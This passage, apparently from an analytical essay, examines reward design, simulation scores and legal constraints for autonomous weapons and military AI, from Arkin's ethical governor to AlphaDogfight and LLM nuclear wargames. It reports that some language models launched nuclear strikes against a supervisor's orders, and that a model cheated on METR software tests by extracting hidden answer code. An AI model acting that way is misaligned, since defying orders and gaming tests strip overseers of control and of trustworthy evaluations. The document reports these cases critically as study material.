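| Priorities | Steps taken | Steps on the road | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalties for using the road and for collisions | 28.6 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
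| Heavy penalty for time, moderate ones for the road and collisions | 14.2 | 6.07 | 2.14 |
| Medium penalty for time, none for the road, heavy for collisions | 20.9 | 6.65 | 0.44 |
| Small penalty for time, none for the road, heavy for collisions | 25.3 | 5.80 | 0.26 |

Whether the agent followed the traffic rule depended on the weights. That is useful in a training simulator, where an instructor may want either a reckless or a cautious opponent. But whoever set the weights in a weapon could make it ignore a legal rule.

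Källström and Heintz describe the agent with the heaviest penalties as always avoiding the road, but it still took about two steps on the road per hundred episodes, possibly because of randomness left over from training. A prohibition would have reduced that to zero. They also acknowledge that their method depends on linear weighting, which can miss some compromises.

Källström and Heintz then moved to the software in Saab's training simulators for the Gripen fighter. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Effective Pilot Training* (2019) describes an aircraft flying to a target with an air-defence system in the way. The three objectives were progress towards the target, time, and staying out of range of the air defences. They compared adjustable agents with agents trained separately for each of three settings.

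The adjustable agents did about as well at two of the settings. At the setting that put the most weight on avoiding the air defences, one of the five agents failed to reach the target, which lowered the average. In training, this failure would only have given the pilot a poor opponent, but in a real system it could have lost the mission for a commander who asked for more caution.

Källström (2020), in *Adaptive Agent-Based Simulation for Individualized Training*, lists the conflicting objectives in this kind of simulation as mission goals, use of resources, safety, and what the trainee needs to learn. The last may require an opponent to fly less well than it could. In the Gripen test, the safety objective covered only the aircraft's own exposure to air defences. Källström planned to replace some of the agents with human pilots in two-against-two air fights, to see how well people and agents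 worked together.

Developers could add civilian harm to the list of events without changing the method. Its weight would then be adjustable like those of the other events, unless developers fixed it or enforced a limit on civilian harm separately.

### Learning proportionality from a table

In a 2026 conference paper, *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis used reinforcement learning to train a program that judges whether an attack is proportionate. The program advises people and does not choose or carry out attacks.

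Each situation has four features. Civilian injury, civilian deaths and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 situations. An expert rule labels each one proportionate or disproportionate. During training, the program receives a random situation and picks a label. It gets +10 if the label matches the expert rule and −10 if not.

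Maathuis used tabular Q-learning. With two labels and 54 situations, the table of estimates has only 108 entries. Maathuis trained one version that counted only physical injury and another that also counted psychological injury. Both labelled all 54 situations correctly.

The program had trained on every situation in the test, so its perfect score shows only that it had memorised the expert rule. Its table has no entry for a new kind of situation, and learning about one situation does not change its estimates for the other 53.

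Under the rule that counts only physical injury, 20 situations are disproportionate, compared with 22 under the other rule. The program's answers changed because the expert rule changed, so the legal judgement came from the rule and not from the program's own working.

People have to make other difficult judgements before the program starts. They must estimate how many civilians an attack will kill, decide whether that number is medium or high, and do the same for military advantage. If four deaths and ten deaths both count as medium, the program cannot treat them differently. Lawyers would argue mostly about these estimates and about the cutoff in the expert rule.

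The scalar reward also penalizes the program as much for rejecting a proportionate attack as for approving a disproportionate one. This made no difference once the program stopped making mistakes, but it would matter in a larger model with uncertain information.

Maathuis concludes that the results support using reinforcement learning to assess proportionality, even in highly autonomous systems, but a test on 54 known situations is too weak to support that conclusion. She suggests adding noise and missing information, and replacing the table with a neural network that could generalise. Either change would make the test much more informative.

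She also writes that few studies have turned proportionality into something a system can learn. No published work discussed here has trained an agent that both fights and has a legal or humanitarian objective, though armed forces may have done so in secret. The TU Wien work on ranked norms did not involve combat, and DARPA's ASIMOV programme aims to measure how well autonomous systems follow ethical norms.

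### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, who worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to keep lethal robots within the laws of war and their rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. The US Army Research Office funded the work, according to *Governing lethal behavior* (Arkin, 2008). *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) then described a prototype component that checks lethal actions before the system carries them out.

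A planner proposes an action, and the governor checks it against a set of written constraints. If the action is permitted, it goes ahead. Otherwise, the governor replaces it with a null response, so the system does not fire. It also notifies the planner, which can look for another plan, and alerts the operator to the constraint the action might have broken.

This check does not use the planner's score, so a governor that forbids shooting someone who is surrendering would block the shot however valuable the mission was. The planner could be a learned policy or a hand-written program.

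The governor has to consider the alternatives to a proposed action as well as check a list of forbidden targets. In the fuel truck case, whether the system may strike beside the bus stop depends on whether it could wait for an empty road without losing the truck.

Replanning increases the chance that the governor will approve a forbidden attack. If the governor wrongly approves 5% of forbidden attacks, and the planner submits 20 slightly different versions of one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This assumes the mistakes are independent, but similar plans would probably produce similar mistakes. Even so, a governor is safer with a planner that is designed to favor lawful attacks than with one that optimizes only for the mission.

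Arkin's design went beyond blocking actions. The abstract of his longer report, quoted on FoAM's *robot ethics* page, also proposes building ethical constraints into the robot's behaviours from the start, using emotion-like functions to adjust its behaviour after an unethical action, and having a system advise operators about their responsibility for deploying it. In a demonstration video, Arkin's group gave a robot a form of guilt.

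Arkin, Wagner and Duncan developed a prototype of the responsibility advisor and, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, discussed what could happen if operators could override the system. If operators can override a refusal, the governor restrains the planner but not the people in charge. Hyman reports in *Communications of the ACM* that military lawyers would receive a message for review after the action. Arkin hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

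The 2009 prototype is evidence that such a component can be built and demonstrated, but not that it would work in combat. Arkin had earlier called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). He told Hyman that he did not know whether the Defense Department would use the design. He told Robohub that his group had developed a version for health care.

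### Can a machine follow the laws of war?

Arkin argues more broadly that robots could one day follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. He cites a US Army survey of soldiers returning from Iraq, some of whom had permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. He argues that a robot would not shoot out of fear or anger, might have better sensors, and would only have to improve on human conduct rather than be perfect. He acknowledges that this is "no simple task" and that even people struggle to identify legitimate targets in the confusion of war.

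Schieman (2024), of the US Military Academy at West Point, objects in *LAWS and the Law* that following the law is much harder than this argument suggests. He accepts that soldiers often break the law, but thinks they can usually understand what it requires, and he doubts that machines can.

One difficulty is that laws vary greatly in how specific they are. Unlike a computer command, which specifies an exact action under an exact condition, a legal rule may set a general standard that applies differently in many situations. People handle this variety without much thought, but engineers would have to represent it explicitly in software.

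Legal rules also contain words that can be read in different ways. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman points out that this rule can be very restrictive or permissive, depending on how strictly "reasonable" is read. He compares this to telling his son not to hit people, when he means something closer to never hitting anyone who isn't hurting the boy. Even that version leaves out much of what people think about self-defence.

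The remaining difficulty, which Schieman calls global reasoning, is that a rule often makes sense only alongside other rules and past cases. The 1907 Hague Regulations prohibit killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, but a machine could not learn that reading from the sentence alone. Interpretations also change over time.

He gives a more practical example from counter-insurgency. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. Rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to attack unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving medical care, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. But medical vehicles are protected so that they can help the wounded, and that reason seems to apply to some unmarked vehicles too. The written rules do not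 specify how to balance helping the wounded against stopping fighters from recovering weapons and intelligence.

The best reply is that a machine need not understand the law if it reliably acts within it. Commanders care whether a system attacks civilians, not whether it has a concept of a civilian. Schieman partly sympathizes with this view and accepts that such machines might leave all sides in a war much better off.

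Schieman answers that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct might learn only something close to the rule. Instead of never targeting civilians, it might learn not to target them in circumstances like those in its training. It would behave the same under either rule until an unfamiliar situation arose, and developers could not easily check which one it had learned. He also argues that learned systems cope badly with situations unlike their training. Newer systems may cope better, but testers still can't try every situation.

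Schieman's answer works better against a learned policy than against Arkin's governor, which Schieman does not discuss. The governor's constraints are explicit, so they can include an absolute rule against targeting civilians. Arkin told Robohub that the logic often does not have to be deep because the rules are already so explicit. A governor could also block every attack that it cannot clearly identify as lawful. It would then need to identify only the simplest lawful attacks, but it would abandon many missions that a soldier could lawfully complete.

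This handles vague words well, but it doesn't remove the need for context. An unmarked truck carrying wounded fighters could meet every written condition for a lawful target and look like a simple case. A soldier who saw stretchers in the back might hold fire, but the governor would do so only if its sensors had detected the wounded and someone had written a constraint that covered the situation.

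## What do scores in simulated combat say about real decisions?

Most of the combat agents described so far have fought only in simulators, where they can crash thousands of times without harm. Their developers report kills, wins and success rates, which measure how well a policy does under one simulator's rules. These scores are evidence about real combat only if those rules resemble real combat in the ways that matter for the decision. AlphaDogfight, the 2020 contest in which a program beat an F-16 pilot, is a useful case because its organisers openly described its shortcuts and similar agents later flew a real aircraft.

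### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held a contest to find out whether a program could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams entered, ranging from a university research institute to Lockheed Martin. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest from the organisers' side. They worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator and the practice opponents. In the August 2020 final, a small company called Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Heron's program, Falco, then won all five fights against an F-16 instructor with the call sign Banger, who had over 2,000 hours in the aircraft.

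Each aircraft had a store of health and did damage by keeping its opponent inside an invisible cone, one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, instead of firing a gun. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the final, explains that developers therefore didn't have to train a program to decide when to fire, for which they had very little data.

Falco mostly won by flying hard at its opponent and aiming more precisely. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said that in the fights against Lockheed both aircraft were often pointing at each other and doing damage. Falco won many of them because it held its aim for fractions of a second longer. A record of wins doesn't show how much damage the winner took. An aircraft that finishes with almost no health left still wins in the simulator, but a real aircraft that badly damaged might not get home.

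Falco also had exact information about both aircraft. APL designed Banger's display to give him matching information, but Falco adjusted its controls roughly ten times a second, and no person can read and act on exact figures that quickly. Banger sat in a chair wearing a virtual-reality headset, so he did not feel the forces of a hard turn.

Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit the angles at which they can fire their guns. The simulator enforced neither rule, and DARPA's programme manager said both aircraft broke them routinely. Banger thought years of following these rules had given him habits that Falco could exploit. A real enemy would not follow them either, so leaving them out made the fight more realistic in one way, but it also let Falco win with passes that no air force would allow in practice.

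DeMay and colleagues also warn that reward shaping, which gives smaller rewards along the way, tends to encourage behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". Suppose an agent gets 1 point for each second it spends behind an enemy and 100 for shooting it down. It earns 120 points if it shoots the enemy down after 20 seconds, but 300 if it follows the enemy for five minutes without firing. APL started its own agents on easy tasks and gradually made them harder, which can remove the need for shaping. But the final score was still damage from a cone, a proxy for shooting.

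### From the simulator to the aircraft

In December 2022, agents flew the X-62A, an F-16 the US Air Force had modified to test autonomy. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) describes 12 flights of the real aircraft against simulated opponents. In 2023, the X-62A flew against F-16s with human pilots. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air.

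Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, but never had to during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so moving from simulator to aircraft probably required further development.

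Agents trained in simulation could control a real fighter through a dogfight, and DARPA said that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024). It is unknown whether their ability to win also transferred from simulation. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme manager by then, withheld the win–loss record on national security grounds and said that gaps remained between simulated and real tests (Defense One, 2024). The published distances also suggest that the live fights did not include the very close passes common in the simulator.

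The agents still had unusually good information. Search (2025), a US Air Force test pilot, points out in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the X-62A received its opponent's data directly instead of finding the opponent with its own sensors. A real enemy would not transmit its position. The data consisted of perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits every second. A radar warning receiver can also report a threat that isn't there, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft against the sky. Search adds that the X-62A flights did not include missions beyond air-to-air combat.

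Safety limits written by engineers have also worked in flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports on September 2024 flights of the X-62A that tested control barrier functions, which keep a system out of unsafe situations. A human pilot flew the aircraft and sometimes deliberately pushed against the limits. The software passed all 14 test points.

In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab put Centaur, a learned agent from the defence company Helsing, into an ordinary Gripen E fighter. Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, describes the project in the presentation *AI on wings*. It began on 1 January, and Centaur first flew on 28 May. Each week Helsing trained a new version for three or four days, which gave it about 30 years of simulated experience. Centaur's task was to fight with missiles beyond visual range, with help from a surveillance aircraft.

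In the slides, Nilsson answers "Who won?" with "50/50…in May" but doesn't give the number of fights or define a win. This is a company's account of its own project, so it is weak evidence about fighting skill. It also can't be compared with Falco's 5–0, because the task and the opponents were different. Centaur's inputs, which include radar data and rules of engagement, seem closer to those of a real mission, though the slides don't show how the rules affect its behavior.

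Trials in 2026 have added little public evidence about decisions made by learned policies. For example, the uncrewed jet that took directives from an F-22 pilot may not have used a learned policy.

### Where a simulated fight differs from a real one

AlphaDogfight awarded points for damage, but a commander might only want to keep enemy aircraft away from a convoy. If an enemy turned for home, that commander would have succeeded, but Falco would get no points. A policy trained on damage would therefore learn to chase the enemy, even though military necessity, interpreted as a restraint, favours letting it go if it no longer threatens the convoy.

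A damage cone also doesn't model bullets that miss. Real cannon shells and wreckage fall on whatever is below, but the simulator contained only two aircraft, so a fight over a city would have scored the same as a fight over the sea. A penalty for civilian deaths would have had no effect, as in the simulation by Selmonaj and colleagues.

Perfect information can make a well-designed reward look safer than it is. In the fuel truck case, a penalty of 2 points per bystander made waiting score higher than striking at once, by 92 to 88. A simulator gives the system the correct count of five people at the bus stop. In the field, a roof might hide three of them from its camera. The system would then calculate a score of 98 − 4 = 94 for striking at once, and would strike. The simulated score would not reveal this problem, because the policy and the penalty are the same in both cases.

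Losing a simulated fight only lowers a score. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and breaking off 0. A reckless tactic that wins 80% of fights and loses the rest averages 0.6. A careful one that wins half and breaks off from the other half averages 0.5, so training favours the reckless one. If losing a real aircraft and its pilot were worth −3, the reckless tactic would average 0.2 and the careful one would still average 0.5. For an uncrewed aircraft, the smaller penalty may be reasonable. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the risky head-on shots. But even if an attacker can accept losing its own aircraft, it cannot assume that people on the ground below accept the same risk.

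Episodes also end early, so later events don't affect the policy. If a mission ends when a bridge falls, the score doesn't account for an ambulance that needs to cross the next morning. Developers could run the simulation for another week, but they would have to model traffic, hospitals and repairs, and a reward that arrives a week after the strike is hard to learn from.

Finally, a real enemy learns, and an enemy air force might have months to find a weakness, whereas Banger had about ten minutes. Falco had trained against a league of 102 other agents, which gave it practice against many styles of flying, but its developers could not update it during the final, while Banger could change his tactics. In the fifth fight he flew down towards the minimum altitude and survived for longer, though he still lost. The tactic was sensible because Heron's earlier agents had flown below that altitude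 in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had fixed the problem before the final.

Enemy adaptation also affects humanitarian objectives. If a weapon reliably holds fire near civilians, an enemy may start parking its trucks beside them. A simulated enemy that doesn't learn would never do this, so the mission and protection scores could both be higher in the simulator than in a long war.

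### Language models in wargames

Researchers have also scored large language models in simulated crises. Unlike the policies in a drone or a fighter, these models were trained mainly on text, and armed forces are interested in them mostly for analysis and advice. But people still use the results to predict how the models would behave in a real crisis, which raises the same problem as a dogfight score.

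In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, language models controlled eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. All five models tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. The same paper describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, in which some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and models with better reasoning were no safer.

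Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, both chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Each also announced an intended action, which could deliberately differ from the one it chose. Occasionally, the simulation replaced an action with a more severe one to represent an accident.

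Payne ran 21 games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

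The last column can mislead because it includes both accidental and deliberate all-out wars. Gemini chose its only one deliberately, but both of GPT-5.2's happened when accidents escalated a less extreme choice. In one of those cases, GPT-5.2 had described its intended strikes as strictly limited to military targets. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior a great deal. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios could have contributed. But testing GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have made it look far more restrained than it was.

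The scoring probably encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore tended to lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but none of the conditions for winning depended on the number of deaths. Payne used territory as a proxy for strategic advantage in general, but a real government would hardly consider it a victory to gain a province and lose its capital.

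The scoring can't explain all of the results, though. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns. Both pairs played under the same rules, so the models must account for some of the difference. The comparison is rough because there were so few games, but it is better evidence than the overall figure of 95%, which depends heavily on how the game awarded territory.

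Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have done the same under those rules. Other studies have compared models with people. Payne describes one of them, a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, as finding models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the experiment's own, milder wording, that models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change with the scenario. The same paper notes that Payne ran every game in English, and investigates whether prompts in other languages can make models more restrained.

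*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared several models with people over two rounds of a crisis. Both the models and the people generally chose harsher actions in the second round. Mistral's choices hardened the most and Qwen's the least, with the people's somewhere in between. Some of the escalation researchers see in models may therefore be an ordinary response to a worsening scenario.

Even if models closely matched human players, the comparison would be imperfect, because nobody dies when a player chooses a nuclear strike in a wargame. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) instead compares models' actions in an invented dispute over Greenland with how states behaved in real territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This could help check how models handle threats and limited force, but it can't provide a normal rate of nuclear use, because no crisis between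 great powers has ended in nuclear war. Payne suggests this may be partly luck, in which case the historical record makes people look more restrained than they would be under enough pressure.

### One test with three scores

An evaluator's choices can change a score even after the test is over. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

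GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
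|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measure of what the model could do. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results.

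Combat tests could have the same problem. Suppose a drone flies 100 simulated missions. It completes 60 within the rules, completes 20 by leaving its permitted area, and fails 20. Its success rate is 60% if the violations count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 75% if testers leave them out. For a weapon, counting them as failures is surely right. But testers will count any violations they miss as successes, which will raise the score.

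### Do separate scores close the gap?

AlphaDogfight would have been more informative if the organisers had reported the damage Falco took and the number of passes within 500 feet alongside its five wins. Readers could then have asked whether Falco would still have won without those passes. They can't tell from the number of wins alone that there was a trade-off to discuss.

The X-62A tests treated safety separately from winning. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies involved, describes strict criteria for stopping a fight, including a minimum altitude, and calls near-zero safety violations a top priority. The results officials released were about safety, so they can support a claim that the agents flew safely, but not that they fought well.

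The best argument for a vector reward in combat is that training and testing with separate scores for the mission, force and civilian harm lets developers see when one improves at another's expense. They can also notice suspicious combinations of scores, as the testers of Hamilton's imaginary drone could have done by counting vetoes. With a single total, they would see only a rising score and could mistake it for ordinary progress.

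However, each entry in the list is still a proxy. Suppose a simulator places civilians only inside buildings because its designers used census data, so the simulated bus stop is empty. The returns in the fuel truck case are then (98, 0) for striking at once and (92, 0) for waiting. Striking at once scores higher on the mission and the same on protection, so no weighting, ranking or limit would favour waiting. The system would therefore strike at once even when the real bus stop is crowded, although its developers chose the right objectives.

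The vector might even make this mistake harder to notice. A commander who sees only a mission score knows that it leaves civilians out, but a protection score with no recorded harm in 10,000 missions may suggest that someone has checked the risk to them. Training can make this worse by producing policies that exploit the details of a measure. If the protection score counts only people within 30 metres of an explosion, a policy is not penalised for striking when they are 31 metres away, even if the blast reaches them.

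Developers can fix a bad measure more easily when it has its own score. An expert on blast injuries, for example, could examine the 30-metre rule without having to understand the whole reward. But someone has to suspect the rule first. Comparing the scores won't reveal the error if they all come from the same simulator, because one false assumption about where people stand can affect every score.

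Separate scores therefore help most when developers have measured the right things but combined them badly. They help much less when the measurements are wrong. They don't fix flaws in the simulated world, such as perfect sensors or an enemy that never learns, because dividing the reward doesn't change that world.

### What simulation can still show

Simulation is still useful because developers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which would be impossible with real weapons and real bystanders. Heron could find out that its agents kept hitting the altitude floor, and fix the problem, without losing an aircraft. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 likewise showed behaviour under deadlines that it had mostly not shown without them.

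A failure in simulation is often stronger evidence than a success. Suppose half of systems are fit for use, and 90% of those would pass a simulated test, but so would 60% of unfit ones because the simulator makes the task too easy. Passing then raises the chance that a system is fit from 50% to only 60% (0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30)), while failing lowers it to 20% (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20)). The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever most unfit systems would pass and very few fit ones would fail. It would not hold if the simulator were unrealistically hard or had a bug that made fit systems fail.

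The strength of the evidence also depends on what is being simulated. Engineers can check a model of an F-16 against measurements from real flights, and the X-62A tests suggest that flying skills learned with such models can carry over to real aircraft. There is no comparable model of how a frightened crowd will move or how a wounded soldier will try to surrender. A high score for protecting simulated people therefore deserves less trust than a high score for flying, even when both come from the same test.

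In the fuel truck case, developers could begin with a simulation in which all five people are in plain view. If the system strikes anyway, the developers have found a serious fault without putting anyone at risk. If it waits, they still have to find out whether its camera can detect people under a bus shelter in the rain.

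## Who decides the trade-off, and can it be decided in advance?

Even if a camera detects all five people at the bus stop, the system's decision depends on the penalty assigned to each bystander. The system strikes at once if the penalty is 1 point and waits if it is 2. Someone has to choose that number, possibly years before the truck stops there.

### Three times to choose

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three cases by when people can state the weights, or relative importance, of their objectives. In the known weights case, people state the weights before training, which produces one policy. In the unknown weights case, people know how they will combine the objectives but learn the weights only when they are about to use the system, so they need a policy ready for every weighting. In the decision support case,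 people cannot state the weights at all, so the computer works out a set of policies and they choose one.

The survey uses civilian examples. The table applies the survey's cases to a military chain of command, though real armed forces might divide the work differently.

| Role | Known weights | Unknown weights | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Sets prohibitions and limits | Sets the range of permitted weights | Sets who may choose a policy |
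| Designer | Turns the limits into numbers | Trains policies for the whole range | Determines which policies appear on the list |
| Legal adviser | Reviews the one policy before use | Advises on the weights for each mission | Removes unlawful policies from the list |
| Commander | Decides where and when to use the weapon | Sets the weights | Chooses the policy |
| Operator | Launches the weapon and may be able to stop it | Enters the weights | Chooses only if the commander delegates the choice |

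Even when the weights are known, the designer still has a lot to decide. A legislator can ban excessive harm, but the word "excessive" doesn't specify how many points to subtract per bystander, so an engineer may end up choosing the figure. The engineer also cannot foresee every mission. Suppose the truck is about to refuel a missile launcher that will fire on a town, so each minute of delay should subtract 5 points instead of 1. At 2 points per bystander, striking after two minutes then scores 100 − 10 − 10 = 80, and waiting until the eighth minute scores 100 − 40 = 60. But a system with the original weights still calculates 88 for striking and 92 for waiting, so it waits.

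A commander could correct the trade-off before launch if the weights on the system's objectives were left unknown during planning. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that has to pay for its pollution at a price that changes from day to day. Its planners can prepare a set of policies in advance and pick one when they know the price.

No market sets a price for civilian harm, so a commander who enters a weight for it is making a judgement, perhaps in units that mean little outside the laboratory. Small changes to the weight can also have large effects. A commander who wanted slightly more speed could switch the system from the earlier policy C, which always protects civilians, to policy A, which never does.

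With decision support, people can choose between policies without first putting a numerical weight on each objective. In another example from the survey, a new train line would make the transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. Planners could use house prices to estimate the loss, but Roijers and colleagues point out that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives. They think the difficulty is greatest when a committee or legislature has to choose, because its members want different things. Allied governments that could not agree on a weight for civilian harm might still agree on a policy.

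However, the commander can choose only from the policies on the list. If the designers considered only linear weights, the commander would not see policy B or know that a compromise existed. The list also shows only how each policy performs on average. A commander who picks a policy before launch has not judged the strike at the bus stop, because nobody knew about the bus stop then. To judge that strike, someone would have to compare the options while the truck was still there, which requires a working radio link and enough time.

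### A setting that works in both directions

Adjustable weights, like those in Källström and Heintz's simulated agents, could be a safeguard in a weapon. A commander who learns that refugees have moved into an area could quickly raise the penalty for harming bystanders.

The same setting lets a commander lower the penalty until the system strikes the bus stop. A commander might do this because the missile launcher is about to fire, or because the unit is behind schedule and the weapon keeps waiting, and the system behaves the same way in either case.

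A legislator could set a minimum penalty weight, but that would not guarantee a minimum standard of conduct. Waiting lowers the system's score by 6 points, so the system waits only if the penalty per bystander multiplied by the number of bystanders is more than 6. A minimum penalty of 2 therefore protects a queue of five people but not one person standing alone, who would need a penalty above 6. The law does not say that a single bystander may die to save six minutes. Developers would do better to put this protection outside the adjustable weights, by removing the option to strike at once whenever waiting would sacrifice nothing of military value.

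Another safeguard is to let commanders raise the penalty but not lower it. This would prevent the misuse, but it would also block the legitimate change when the missile launcher is about to fire. Under this rule, commanders at each level could also keep raising the penalty until the weapon hardly ever attacked. Troops might then turn to artillery, which could harm more people. A compromise would be to let any commander raise the penalty but require a second person's approval to lower it, and to record who made each change and why.

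In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House requires national security agencies to ensure that AI is "steerable", meaning that people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. The requirement does not specify a direction, so it covers settings for both more and less caution. AI must also be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action.

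The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable a system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company could probably still build in a minimum level of caution if the government approved it, but could not keep a remote lock on the setting. How much control companies should have is still disputed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

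### Can proportionality be put into numbers?

All of these arrangements assume that someone can compare civilian harm with military advantage well enough to train a system or choose its settings. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Many critics go further and say that proportionality is a human judgement about a particular situation, and that lives and military gains have no common unit.

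This objection often combines three claims: that the values have no common measure, that a measure exists but nobody knows it, and that a machine should not apply any measure, even a correct one.

Suppose a commander cannot say whether killing two civilians would be excessive for delaying a convoy by a day. If the harm and the advantage balanced exactly, one more hour of delay would make the attack acceptable. Most commanders would probably still hesitate, which suggests that the values have no common measure. Such a commander violates completeness, one of the axioms behind scalar rewards, because they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. However, a commander would hesitate in the same way if there were an exact limit and they didn't know where it was, so it is hard to tell from people's choices whether a common measure is missing or merely unknown.

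If civilian harm and military advantage have no common measure, no penalty per bystander is correct. But many attacks can be judged without such a penalty. Four deaths are excessive for an empty lorry on almost any view, and if waiting would lose no military advantage, it is better to wait until the road is empty. A system that estimates harm and advantage separately could act in clear cases like these and leave the others to a person, although people may disagree about which cases are clear.

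If the measure exists but is unknown, more research might narrow disagreement about it. Suppose ten military lawyers each name the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept for destroying a particular depot, and their answers range from 2 to 20, with a median of 6. Setting the limit at 6 would hide the disagreement and permit attacks that several of the lawyers consider unlawful. A more cautious system would attack on its own only when it expected fewer than 2 civilian deaths, and would refer attacks with 2 to 20 expected deaths to a person.

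The claim that a machine should not apply the measure is a moral one, so better sensors or agreement among lawyers would not settle it. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision", even if it is more accurate than a person. On his view, a human should make a new decision each time.

Those who favour explicit numbers reply that commanders already compare harm with advantage whenever they approve or cancel an attack. Roijers and colleagues similarly assume that anyone choosing between policies applies some utility function, even if only implicitly. That assumption is reasonable for designing algorithms, but it doesn't show that commanders have a stable exchange rate between harm and advantage. A commander who approves an attack on Monday has shown only that they found it acceptable then, and they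 might reject the same attack on Friday. Numbers fitted to such choices would reproduce any inconsistency or average it away.

The better argument for numbers is that other people can inspect them. A reviewer can ask why the penalty is 2 rather than 3, rerun the mission at 3, and see what changes. Nobody can rerun a commander's decision with one value changed, and the reasons a commander gives afterwards may not be the ones that mattered. But a precise penalty can make a rough estimate look exact. If the expected number of deaths could be anywhere from one to twelve, debating whether the penalty should be 2 or 3 may distract from that larger uncertainty.

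### Heller's challenge

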